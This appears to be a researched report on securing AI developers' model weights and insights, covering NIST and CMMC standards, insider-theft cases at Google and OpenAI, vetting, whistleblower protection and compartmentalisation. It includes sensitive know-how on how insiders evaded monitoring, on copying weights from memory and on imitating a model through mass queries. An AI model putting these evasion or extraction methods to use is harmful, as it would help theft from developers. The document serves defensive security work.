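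The media protection family covers drives, backup copies and paper. Drives in a cluster fail routinely, and the manufacturer may want a faulty one back under warranty. The developer must wipe the drive before returning it, or else destroy it. If the drive was encrypted, destroying the key is enough, which helps when the drive is too damaged to wipe. During training, software saves partly trained copies of the model, called checkpoints. Staff can easily forget these, although a late checkpoint may be almost as valuable as the finished weights. Evaluation results are more likely to leak through a printout or a removable drive. Revision 3 lets each organisation decide which types of media to restrict, but it bans removable media that have no identifiable owner.

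Organisations must screen people before giving them access. NIST SP 800-171 lists qualities to look for, such as integrity, loyalty and reliability, but it sets no minimum depth for the check and lets the organisation decide when to repeat it. On a cluster, screening should also cover the cloud provider's technicians. Under a related requirement, maintenance workers without authorisation may work only under the supervision of someone who has both the authorisation and the technical skill to follow what they are doing. When screening people with access to evaluation results, a developer is most likely to overlook contractors who write or grade test questions.

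Information flow control governs where information may travel, regardless of who may see it. It suits model weights particularly well because they need to go only to storage, the machines that train or run the model, and a backup site. A developer can block every other route and use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Evaluation results are harder to control because managers, safety teams and outside institutes all have good reasons to receive them. A filter that searches outgoing messages for key words will miss a paraphrase, so limiting how many people receive a result matters more than filtering.

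### How the Defense Department scores compliance

The US Department of Defense (DoD), now also called the Department of War, checks its contractors through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 2, for companies that handle CUI, still uses Revision 2 of SP 800-171. DoD's *CMMC Alignment to NIST Standards* (2025) postpones the move to Revision 3 until the department makes a new rule. Contractors may adopt Revision 3 early if they still meet Revision 2.

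*CMMC Scoring Methodology*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the scoring rule. An assessor marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and does not accept draft documents as evidence. The contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each unmet requirement, depending on how much damage the omission could do. Scores can fall as low as -203, and the minimum passing score is 88. Only multi-factor authentication and encryption can earn partial credit. The assessor cannot complete the assessment without an up-to-date system security plan, which describes the system and how it meets the requirements.

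Suppose a hypothetical developer with CUI on its cluster fails the Revision 2 versions of the requirements discussed above and meets the other 104.

| Unmet requirement | What the assessor finds | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Every engineer can open every file | 3 |
| Multi-factor authentication | Everyone logs in with only a password | 5 |
| Audit logging | The cluster keeps no usable logs | 5 |
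| Media sanitisation | Old drives leave the building without wiping | 5 |
| Personnel screening | New staff get access before any checks | 3 |
| Information flow | Files can go to any destination | 1 |
| Total | | 22 |

The developer scores exactly 88 despite serious security failures. Requiring a second factor for remote users and administrators would raise the score to 90. But a contractor with unmet requirements also needs a plan of action for fixing them. According to Ancitus, an unofficial guide to the programme, a contractor can pass conditionally only if each open item is worth no more than one point, with an exception for some encryption. Five of these six failures would therefore block the developer. A real company this careless would probably lose further points on related requirements, such as multi-factor authentication during remote maintenance.

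The example also shows that the scoring method fits AI poorly. Information flow is worth only one point because the department treats its effect as limited or indirect, yet it may be the most useful of the six for protecting model weights. The requirements to guard the network boundary and to block traffic by default, worth five points each, partly serve the same purpose. A developer that uses the scoring method internally should still change the values to reflect its own secrets.

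For now, most contractors assess themselves. The department had planned to require independent assessments for contracts involving CUI from 10 November 2026, but suspended the plan on 13 July. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) quotes the department's complaint of "significant and often prohibitive burdens" and cites a government estimate that compliance can cost a small business nearly $600,000. Contractors must still meet Revision 2. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* reports that the government will still carry out some assessments itself, and that the department's chief information officer began a 60-day review of the programme.

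Self-assessment saves money but gives outsiders less reason to trust the score. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on surveys by two vendors, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which found contractors growing more confident in their compliance while falling behind in their ability to prove it. Vendors have a commercial interest in such findings, but an AI institute about to send sensitive results to a company should still ask for the evidence behind the company's score.

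### SP 800-172 and advanced attackers

SP 800-172 supplements SP 800-171 for CUI connected with an especially important programme or asset. Its requirements address "advanced persistent threats", well-resourced attackers who stay inside a system for a long time and adapt to its defences. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), the current text, is also numbered Revision 3 and replaced the February 2021 edition in May 2026.

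The supplement is designed to limit the damage if an attacker gets in. The 2021 edition included approval by two people for critical operations, searches for intruders already inside the network, isolation of important systems, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Several of these measures suit model weights. For example, if copying weights out of their domain requires approval from two people, a bribed administrator cannot do it alone.

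Agencies choose requirements from the list, and Pillitteri and Ross do not expect any agency to choose every one. A statement that a company "follows SP 800-172" therefore means little unless it names the requirements. The Defense Department has selected 24 requirements from the 2021 edition for CMMC Level 3, which is open only to contractors with a perfect Level 2 score. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), a lawyers' alert, advised companies to plan for the new revision before the department adopts it. An AI developer with no defence contract need not wait for the department and can choose from the new revision now.

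### Other general standards

SP 800-53, the parent catalogue, also covers keeping data accurate and systems running. It is a better source for a developer that wants to defend against strong attackers, but using it takes more expertise because the developer has to choose from a very large number of controls. The SL5 Standard is an overlay on this catalogue, meaning a selection of its controls with additions for a particular purpose.

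ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls to match, and can hire an accredited auditor to certify the result. Customers outside the US are more likely to recognise an ISO certificate than a CMMC score. However, the certificate covers only the activities the organisation included, so a company could obtain one for its customer-support systems without an auditor seeing its training cluster.

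The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and much shorter. It is the only one of these documents written specifically for AI, and it covers threats such as poisoned training data and attacks through a model's public interface. Its principles are too broad for an engineer to configure a server from, so a developer could reasonably take detailed requirements from SP 800-171 and use the British code to look for gaps in them.

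NIST has begun to connect the two approaches. In August 2025 it published a concept paper proposing overlays on SP 800-53 for AI systems, covering generative AI, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The overlay for developers is the most relevant to protecting weights. The concept paper only outlined these overlays, so an assessor could not test a company against them.

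### What the baseline leaves out for AI

SP 800-171 requires encryption for information in storage and in transit across a network, but model weights spend much of their time in use. To run a model, machines must load its weights into memory and calculate with them, normally unencrypted, and a popular model may run all day on thousands of processors. An attacker who controls one of those machines may be able to copy the weights from memory without breaking any encryption. NIST also left out an SP 800-53 control that keeps running programs separate from one another, judging that it did not directly protect the confidentiality of CUI. A developer using a shared cluster should restore that control. SP 800-171 requires monitoring for unusual outgoing traffic but does not limit the total amount of data that may leave. Such a limit is particularly useful for protecting files measured in terabytes.

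The gap is wider for knowledge in people's heads, because the standard mainly covers systems. It requires training on insider threats and deceptive approaches from outsiders, and its guidance on departing staff mentions exit interviews and non-disclosure agreements. But when NIST cut down the larger catalogue, it removed several controls on people, including formal access agreements, penalties for staff who break the rules, and restrictions on social media use. It also omitted the requirement for an insider threat programme, which belongs to a family of management controls outside the baseline. These omissions matter more than most of the technical ones for a company whose best ideas can be explained in a sentence.

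The standard's wording covers internal AI assistants fairly well. It defines a system user to include a process acting for a person, so an assistant should have no more access than the employee using it. If the assistant answers from a shared index of all the company's documents, however, file access rules will not stop it from repeating a restricted finding unless the developer also applies them to the index and to anything the assistant stores between conversations. An assistant that can act on its own also needs limits on its actions, because the standard's training and screening requirements cannot make software more trustworthy.

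Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into any protected system, by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This does not usually give them the original weights, but it can produce a useful imitation for much less than the original cost to develop. Controls on access and information flow do not stop this, because the customers use valid logins and receive only answers that the developer meant to sell. The developer has to look for suspicious patterns across many accounts, limit the number of queries, and restrict outputs that make imitation easier, but an organisation could meet all 97 requirements without doing any of these things.

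NIST's focus on confidentiality also leaves out some indirect routes to a leak. It removed the controls for checking software integrity and inspecting hardware components, although tampering with either can let an attacker in. The new supplier requirements cover part of this problem, but a developer worried about poisoned training data or altered chips will need additional controls from SP 800-53.

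### Why a pass does not show that a capable attacker would fail

SP 800-171 has requirements for passwords, system settings and staff departures. RAND's panel thought even amateurs could exploit weaknesses in all three areas, so an organisation that implements these requirements properly should be much harder for a weak attacker to break into.

An assessor, however, checks whether the organisation meets the requirements and does not try to steal the weights. A control can be in place and still fail against an attacker with a new technique. Penetration testing comes closer to showing whether the controls would stop a theft, but SP 800-171 does not require it.

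The scoring rule also counts some requirements as met despite known weaknesses. A lasting exception passes if the security plan describes it, and a temporary deficiency passes if the organisation is tracking it and making progress on a correction. These allowances are reasonable for a factory machine that cannot run modern security software. But an attacker can still exploit a documented weakness, and a system with a perfect score may contain several. Revision 3's blanks could add to the problem if organisations fill them with generous time limits.

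The Defense Department reserves Level 3 for advanced persistent threats because it does not consider Level 2 sufficient against the strongest attackers. On RAND's scale, a careful implementation of SP 800-171 probably comes closest to SL2, since the standard has no insider threat programme and assumes only moderate harm from a leak. That would be adequate for a benchmark score due out in two weeks. A developer that needs SL4 to protect the weights of a dangerous model should treat the standard as the first part of the work and test the rest by having skilled people attack it.

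## Vetting staff and reducing the insider threat

NIST SP 800-171 requires organisations to screen their staff but lets them decide how thoroughly, and it does not require an insider threat programme. RAND first includes disgruntled employees among the attackers at security level 3, so an AI developer that wants protection at that level or above has to design most of its vetting and insider threat programme itself. Two prosecutions of engineers in the United States give some idea of the problem. A jury convicted one engineer, and the other has pleaded not guilty.

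### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train its large AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he copied confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files covered Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom networking card. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in a later one.

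Court records cited in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* allege that the accused copied the material into Apple's Notes application, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Software that monitored the network for the original documents could easily have missed the PDFs.

Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese startup offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he told Google about neither the offer nor his company. While he was in China promoting his company, an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google so that he would appear to be at work.

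Google learned of some uploads in December 2023, about nineteen months after the first. Ding told an internal investigator that he had wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*, Google officials learned that he had appeared at a Beijing investor conference as a chief executive.

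Several controls were missing or too weak. Staff could evidently send confidential material to a personal cloud account, Google relied on Ding to disclose his outside work, and a colleague could use his badge. His lawyers pointed to another weakness when they argued that many Google employees and contractors could open the same documents. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that the jury rejected this argument.

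In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has sanctioned his business network. The theft went on for almost a year, even though the judge, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

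### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff in San Francisco found an audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and plugged it into the set. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company determined that the device had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

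FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or theft. The following account comes from the prosecutors.

Before the device appeared, Alfozan used an internal productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives were. Someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask about building and hiding a recorder, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (2026). Cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near the conference room, which he was not authorized to enter, about half a dozen times in September. OpenAI installed a camera in the room only after the device was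 discovered, according to KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). On 5 October the new camera recorded him entering and looking behind the television. That day, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left in another room.

The most obvious missing controls were a camera and a door that would have kept him out. (The section after next covers these physical controls and searching rooms for devices.) The case came to light because somebody found the recorder. OpenAI says it then used its own AI models to trace the device to an employee, and has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

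It remains unclear how serious the case is. In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. At a hearing the following week they said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove illusory. The court set the trial for 20 January 2027, a date the defence planned to postpone. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since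 asked to have him returned to custody.

### Measures by stage and level

The table lists measures in the order they apply to an employee, from application to departure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place social-media review and travel limits at ISL4. The other levels are estimates, based on the weakest attacker that each measure would help stop.

| Stage | Measure | Lowest level | Main cost |
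|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Checks on identity, past jobs and references | 1 | A short delay |
| Application | Deeper checks on finances and outside interests, for sensitive posts | 3 | Privacy, and candidates who withdraw |
| Application | Government clearance | 4 | Months of waiting, and the loss of most non-citizens |
| Joining | Confidentiality agreement | 1 | Staff may fear to report danger |
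| Employment | Training against elicitation | 2 | Staff time, and less open discussion |
| Employment | Disclosure of outside work and suspicious approaches | 3 | More paperwork for staff with ties abroad |
| Employment | Monitoring of individual behaviour | 3 | Trust, and investigations of innocent people |
| Employment | Social-media review and limits on foreign travel | 4 | Intrusion into private life |
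| Departure | Prompt removal of access | 1 | Very little |
| Departure | Review of what the person copied | 3 | Investigators' time |

A developer can apply different levels to different staff. If only forty people can access the weights or the most sensitive test transcripts, it can ask those forty to accept level 4 measures and leave the rest of the company at level 2.

### Background checks

An ordinary background check verifies an applicant's identity, past jobs and degrees, and shows whether they have a relevant criminal record. It is most useful against impostors, such as the North Korean IT workers who have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies.

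A background check at hiring would probably not have stopped either engineer. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before the first upload. The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* says Alfozan had been a permanent resident of the US since 2020, and that an online profile, which Reuters could not verify, listed MIT, Berkeley, Meta and Microsoft. That record would normally count in a candidate's favour. People's debts, grievances and job offers change after they join, so a developer should repeat the check when someone moves to a more sensitive post.

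The law limits how far private employers can investigate applicants. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to get an applicant's written permission before buying a report on them, and to show them the report before rejecting them because of it. California employers generally have to make a conditional job offer before asking about convictions. The state also restricts employers' use of credit reports, except for jobs that involve access to trade secrets. US federal law bars most private employers from screening applicants with lie detectors. British data protection law requires employers to justify the information they collect, which is easier to do when vetting an engineer with access to model weights than when vetting a receptionist.

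### Government clearance

A security clearance is a government's judgement that it can trust a person with classified information. American applicants fill in a form covering their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. Officials weigh the results under thirteen guidelines, which include foreign influence, financial trouble, personal conduct, outside activities and past handling of protected information. A debt or a foreign relative does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials consider whether someone could use the debt or relative to pressure the applicant, and whether the applicant was honest about it.

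Britain has several grades of vetting. Security Check is the usual one for regular access to SECRET material and covers finances as well as criminal and security records. Developed Vetting, for regular access to TOP SECRET material, adds a long interview about the applicant's private life.

In the US, a government agency must sponsor a developer for access to classified information before the developer can put forward employees who need that access for security clearances. The process often takes months, and with rare exceptions only US citizens qualify. The citizenship requirement is a serious drawback in AI, where many of the leading researchers in the US come from abroad.

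Clearance improves on private vetting because governments can search intelligence records that employers are not allowed to see, and they keep checking people after clearing them. But Aldrich Ames, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all held top-secret clearances when they took American secrets, so cleared employees still need supervision. For most developers, clearance makes sense for the small group of staff who deal with government testers, because those testers may be unable to discuss classified findings with anyone else.

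### Why a developer cannot simply exclude foreigners

The two cases above involve engineers born abroad, but keeping foreign nationals away from sensitive work is usually illegal in the US. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers from turning away citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Civil rights law separately prohibits discrimination by national origin in hiring, promotions and assignments. Britain's Equality Act treats nationality as part of race, but makes an exception for proportionate measures to safeguard national security.

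Under US export controls, showing certain controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US counts as an export to that person's country, and the employer may need a licence. An employer can therefore be legally required to ask about nationality for export checks but to ignore it when hiring. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export checks had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents. The safest course is to keep the export assessment separate from the hiring decision.

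Export rules would not have kept the technology from either engineer, because both were permanent residents, whom these rules treat like citizens. Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal, since nearly all foreign-born researchers are innocent and a rival can bribe a citizen. A developer that treats its Chinese or Saudi staff as suspects may lose their help, and they are the people most likely to notice an approach from those countries. Rules based on what a post gives access to, applied to everyone who holds it, are fairer and probably more effective.

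### Confidentiality agreements

A confidentiality agreement lists what an employee may not disclose and normally continues to apply after the job ends. It cannot stop anyone from copying a file, but employees who sign it cannot credibly claim that they didn't know the rules. It also helps in court, because American law protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers were in effect arguing that the measures were inadequate when they stressed how many people could read the documents.

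A confidentiality agreement is more useful if it specifies what information it protects. The phrase "all company information" covers trivial details as well as model weights, so it doesn't help a researcher decide what to say at a conference. The agreement could instead refer to the grades on documents and name the kinds of information that people carry in their heads, such as unpublished test results and failed training methods. It should also state what employees remain free to report to the authorities.

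### Elicitation and foreign approaches

Elicitation means drawing information out of someone through what seems to be ordinary conversation. For example, a stranger at a conference might remark to a researcher that her company's new model must have needed twice as much data as the last one, and she might correct him by saying that it needed less. Researchers are especially vulnerable to this because correcting errors is part of their job. Other methods include flattering the person, sharing a minor secret in the hope of hearing one in return, and pretending to know the information already.

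Staff need to practise recognising questions that probe for confidential information and answering them politely. Lectures about spies are unlikely to help much with this. A short list of what the company has already made public gives staff something to talk about, and "we haven't published on that" is also a good reply. They should also know whom to tell afterwards, because an odd question that means little on its own suggests an organised effort if five colleagues have been asked it too. The main drawback for companies is a loss of openness. Reuters, in an investigation carried by NDTV, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas.

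Recruiters can also approach staff openly, with a job offer. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI project. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* quotes one message, "Saudi needs you more then the US", to which he allegedly replied "100", a sign of agreement. Receiving such an offer is legal, and AI researchers get many.

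The US government requires people with security clearances to report close or continuing foreign contacts, most private foreign travel and any suspected contact with foreign intelligence. A private company should require staff to report only outside jobs and directorships, offers from foreign governments, and anyone who presses them for confidential information. A rule that everyone understands lets the company act on an undisclosed directorship without having to prove theft, which matters because a spy will not report honestly. Such a rule would have given Google grounds to question Ding long before December 2023 if it had found his Chinese job. Staff with family abroad will have more to report, and the company should make clear that a report does not count against them so that they are not discouraged from making one.

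### Monitoring

An insider threat programme combines records that different departments normally keep apart, such as file access, building entry, travel and complaints from managers. In Ding's case, anyone who compared badge and travel records would have seen a strong warning sign, because his badge was scanned in California during a trip to China. The questions that Alfozan allegedly asked were harder to spot because engineers look up meeting rooms every day, and no single calendar query would worry a reasonable manager.

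According to a court filing reported by Reuters, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A colleague might have wondered why an engineer wanted to know. An AI assistant will usually answer if the user has permission to see the documents, so a company that gives its staff such a tool loses a small but useful human check. The company can partly replace that check by logging questions and having someone review unusual patterns of questions about executives, security arrangements or projects unrelated to the employee's work. Most alerts will concern innocent people, as a later section shows with numbers.

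Monitoring should therefore stay within clear limits. An employer can record activity on its own systems, provided it tells staff, and can require two people to approve a closer look at any employee. It has no good reason to follow the private accounts of employees' spouses, even though prosecutors cite one such account in the OpenAI case. California law forbids employers from demanding the passwords to employees' personal social media, so a review at ISL4 has to rely on what staff post publicly. A monitoring team that reads private messages to find out who complained about management will quickly lose the staff cooperation that the rest of the programme depends on.

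### Leaving, and afterwards

A staff member's departure is one of the easiest times to prevent a leak. The company should close the person's accounts, cancel their access keys, change shared passwords, collect laptops and badges, and tell partners that the person no longer speaks for it. A short interview can settle honest misunderstandings about who owns which notes.

Closing an employee's accounts does not remove copies made earlier. The uploads that prosecutors listed ended almost eight months before Ding resigned, so a review of his last 90 days would have missed them. Prosecutors also said he downloaded the stolen material to his personal computer less than two weeks before he left, when it was already in his own cloud account. For people who had access to highly graded information, a review should cover at least a year and start when suspicion arises rather than when the employee resigns.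 An employee who has just explained away some confidential uploads should probably lose access to similar files until someone has checked the explanation.

Former employees still owe their old employer confidentiality, and people who held clearances remain bound for life. But former employees may use their general skill and experience, which are hard to separate from the confidential ideas they remember. California will not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. A developer there can offer to keep a departing researcher on the payroll for a few weeks without access, but the researcher can refuse. Those weeks may be long enough to protect an insight that rivals will soon discover anyway. Punishment is also a limited deterrent, since a year in prison may seem minor compared with the rewards of founding a successful AI company.

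### Staff who see danger

Secrecy duties can silence the people best placed to warn the public. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after press reports, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter arguing that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate. Those laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

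Security rules can discourage staff from discussing AI safety, even when nobody intends them to. According to The AZB, OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers over alleged breaches of its policy on sensitive information. The researchers dispute the circumstances and say the dismissals could discourage colleagues from discussing AI safety. Neither outsiders nor colleagues can tell who is right, so colleagues may well keep quiet.

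Keeping staff silent about security problems can make leaks more likely. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had warned leaders and the board about weak security, including wide access to code, since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and Reuters reports that an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. If confidentiality agreements had kept these five people from talking, the public would know less about how well the company protects its secrets.

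The usual reply is that staff can take their concerns to a regulator or government institute, which can receive evidence in confidence, judge it and keep the technical details secret. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, supports this by forbidding developers of the largest models to use contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem, or to retaliate against them for doing so. The protections apply only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

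The act has significant gaps:

- It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher in another team who stumbles on a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which centres on violations of law.
- A catastrophic risk means, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Many serious problems fall short of that.
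- It does not protect disclosures to journalists, and a report to Britain's AISI would also fall outside its list.
- It gives no permission to pass classified information to someone without clearance.

EU whistleblower law is broader in some respects, since it covers contractors and protects people who go public when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger.

Protected reporting channels also depend on recipients who can assess a warning and act on it. An attorney general's office may lack the expertise to judge a technical warning, while most AI institutes have the expertise but no power to order a developer to stop. An employee who gets no response has to choose between staying silent and making a disclosure that the law may not protect. A developer can reduce this problem without new legislation by extending SB 53's protections to all staff and contractors, naming an outside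 recipient with technical knowledge, and keeping the investigation of safety complaints separate from the team that investigates leaks.

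## Limiting who knows what inside the organisation

Vetting lowers the chance that an employee will leak, but it does not limit how much a leaker, or a thief using an employee's login, can take. An organisation limits that by dividing its secrets into compartments, each open only to a named list of people.

### Why insights need compartments

Because insights cannot all be kept in one guarded place, as model weights can, the next best protection is to ensure that no single place or person holds all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation the main principle for protecting insights. The experts they consulted agreed strongly on this measure, though they disagreed about others.

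Compartments limit how much information any one compromise can expose. They also reduce the number of people who know enough to rebuild the developer's whole method elsewhere, which matters when a rival can hire one of them.

Dividing researchers into compartments limits collaboration as well as leaks. As a rough example, suppose 200 researchers share everything, so that one stolen login exposes every insight. If the company splits them into five equal, separate compartments, the login exposes about a fifth of the insights, but the number of pairs of researchers who can discuss their work freely also falls from 19,900 to 3,900. Most of the separated pairs would never have had much to discuss, so the loss depends on which researchers the compartments separate.

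Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each developer to decide how to divide its information, but suggest several boundaries. A developer could separate new model designs from methods of processing training data, current capabilities from plans for future research, or general improvements from techniques specific to dangerous capabilities. The last boundary is probably the best one to draw first, since it isolates the most harmful material and leaves most research unaffected.

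### What each level adds

ISL1 does not compartmentalise information. At ISL2, managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it, and anyone who wants wider access has to justify it. No software enforces this. The study's overview also includes lists of authorised readers at ISL2, although its detailed appendix introduces them at ISL3. Keeping a list takes almost no effort, so a developer could reasonably start one at ISL2.

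ISL3 formalises the arrangement. The company records what each compartment contains and which systems belong to it, and gives each compartment a codeword that reveals nothing about its subject. The key linking codewords to subjects is also secret. People given access to a compartment sign a confidentiality agreement for it and learn what information may move into or out of it. The login system enforces the access list, so deleting a name ends that person's access everywhere. Monitoring software records transfers between compartments and raises an alert if, for example, someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments into one folder.

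At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a thief who steals one set cannot open the others. The operating system tracks sensitive files, marks any copy or export, and blocks marked material from going to unapproved destinations, though it cannot mark a photograph of the screen. The most sensitive compartments no longer share databases, and independent assessors try to breach each boundary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider these measures the main structural defence against a spy hired as a researcher, because the spy sees only one compartment.

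At ISL5, staff in the most sensitive compartments belong to only one compartment. Moving to another requires a formal review and sometimes a waiting period. Data crosses between compartments on physical media with two people present. Different compartments use different suppliers, so one compromised supplier does not expose them all. The one-compartment rule especially hinders AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from several areas.

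The study illustrates the levels with a fictional company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a great deal of computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | What a thief with her account gets |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | The full recipe, pasted into a chat channel with dozens of readers | The recipe |
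| ISL1 | The full recipe, from a repository open to every employee | The recipe |
| ISL2 | A summary, after her manager asks the training team's lead | The summary and her own team's files |
| ISL3 | A sanitised summary, through a logged channel that flags a first transfer | The same, with more risk of detection |
| ISL4 | A summary marked as her copy, after two people approve it | The same, but a leaked copy points back to her |
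| ISL5 | A summary on removable media, from people whose names she does not know | The same, and no network route to the training team |

The largest gain comes at ISL2, when Dr. Chen receives a summary instead of the recipe, which requires no new technology. The higher levels mostly make the rule harder to evade. Even at ISL4 and ISL5, a thief who controls all of Dr. Chen's systems can read the summary, so the study's claim that the thief learns nothing about the training team's work is too strong. Whoever writes the summary has to assume that it will leak one day.

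### Setting up a compartment

A developer with a similar recipe to protect could go through the following steps. The time limits are suggestions.

1. Define the contents. The recipe, its code and the experiments behind it go inside. So do the failed versions, which could save a rival months of work. The fact that the company is trying to train models more cheaply can stay outside.
2. Name an owner and a deputy. The owner should understand the research well enough to judge requests for access, and should answer them within two working days.
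3. List the readers by name, each with a reason and an end date. A team's name is not enough, because new people join teams. The list should include system administrators, executives and the accounts of automated programs.
4. Mark every document with the codeword. Marking individual sections as well lets a colleague extract the harmless parts. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5205.07-V4* (2013) has sample markings for whole documents and for portions of them.
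5. Give the compartment its own code repository, document store and chat channels. Then look for places where copies collect unnoticed, such as backups, meeting recordings, search indexes and calendar entries.
6. Review the list every three months. The owner confirms each name, and someone outside the compartment compares the list with the permissions that the systems actually grant.
7. Close the compartment once the secret is public or out of date. The owner archives one set of documents, deletes the other copies, and tells former readers what they still may not discuss.

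The owner should also write a summary at the start for colleagues who are not on the access list. If ten teams need to know how the recipe affects their work, a good summary can prevent ten requests and ten additions to the list.

### Special access programmes

The American government's nearest equivalent is the special access programme. Even if a person has a top-secret clearance, officials must approve them for the specific programme, "read them in" with a briefing and a signed agreement, and read them out when the work ends. An earlier Department of Defense regulation also applied need-to-know inside each programme, so people who had been read in could not open every file.

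Programmes are deliberately hard to create. The 2009 executive order on classification allows only a few senior officials, such as the Secretary of Defense, to create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the normal rules are inadequate. The order also requires an annual review of every programme. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5205.07-V2* (2015) permitted programmes only "when absolutely necessary" or when a statute required them.

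Special access programmes are also expensive to run. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5205.07-V1* (2015), since replaced by *DoDM 5205.07* (2025), had separate chapters on staff roles, training, security incidents, inspections, visits and contracting. Few companies could run twenty compartments on that scale, but a developer could use the programmes' forms for its two or three most sensitive ones. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) provides these forms to agencies and contractors on a public page, *Special Access Programs & Templates*.

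A company has no such limit on new compartments, since any manager can restrict a folder and forget about it. One senior person should therefore approve every compartment, and each should expire automatically unless its owner renews it. Companies also have weaker penalties, because they can dismiss or sue someone who breaks the rules, but a criminal case depends on prosecutors and on proof of an offence such as trade-secret theft.

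### OpenAI's tents and its shared code

The press has covered internal secrecy at OpenAI in more detail than at any other developer, relying heavily on unnamed sources. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its controls. According to OODA Loop's summary of that report, *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, the effort began in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

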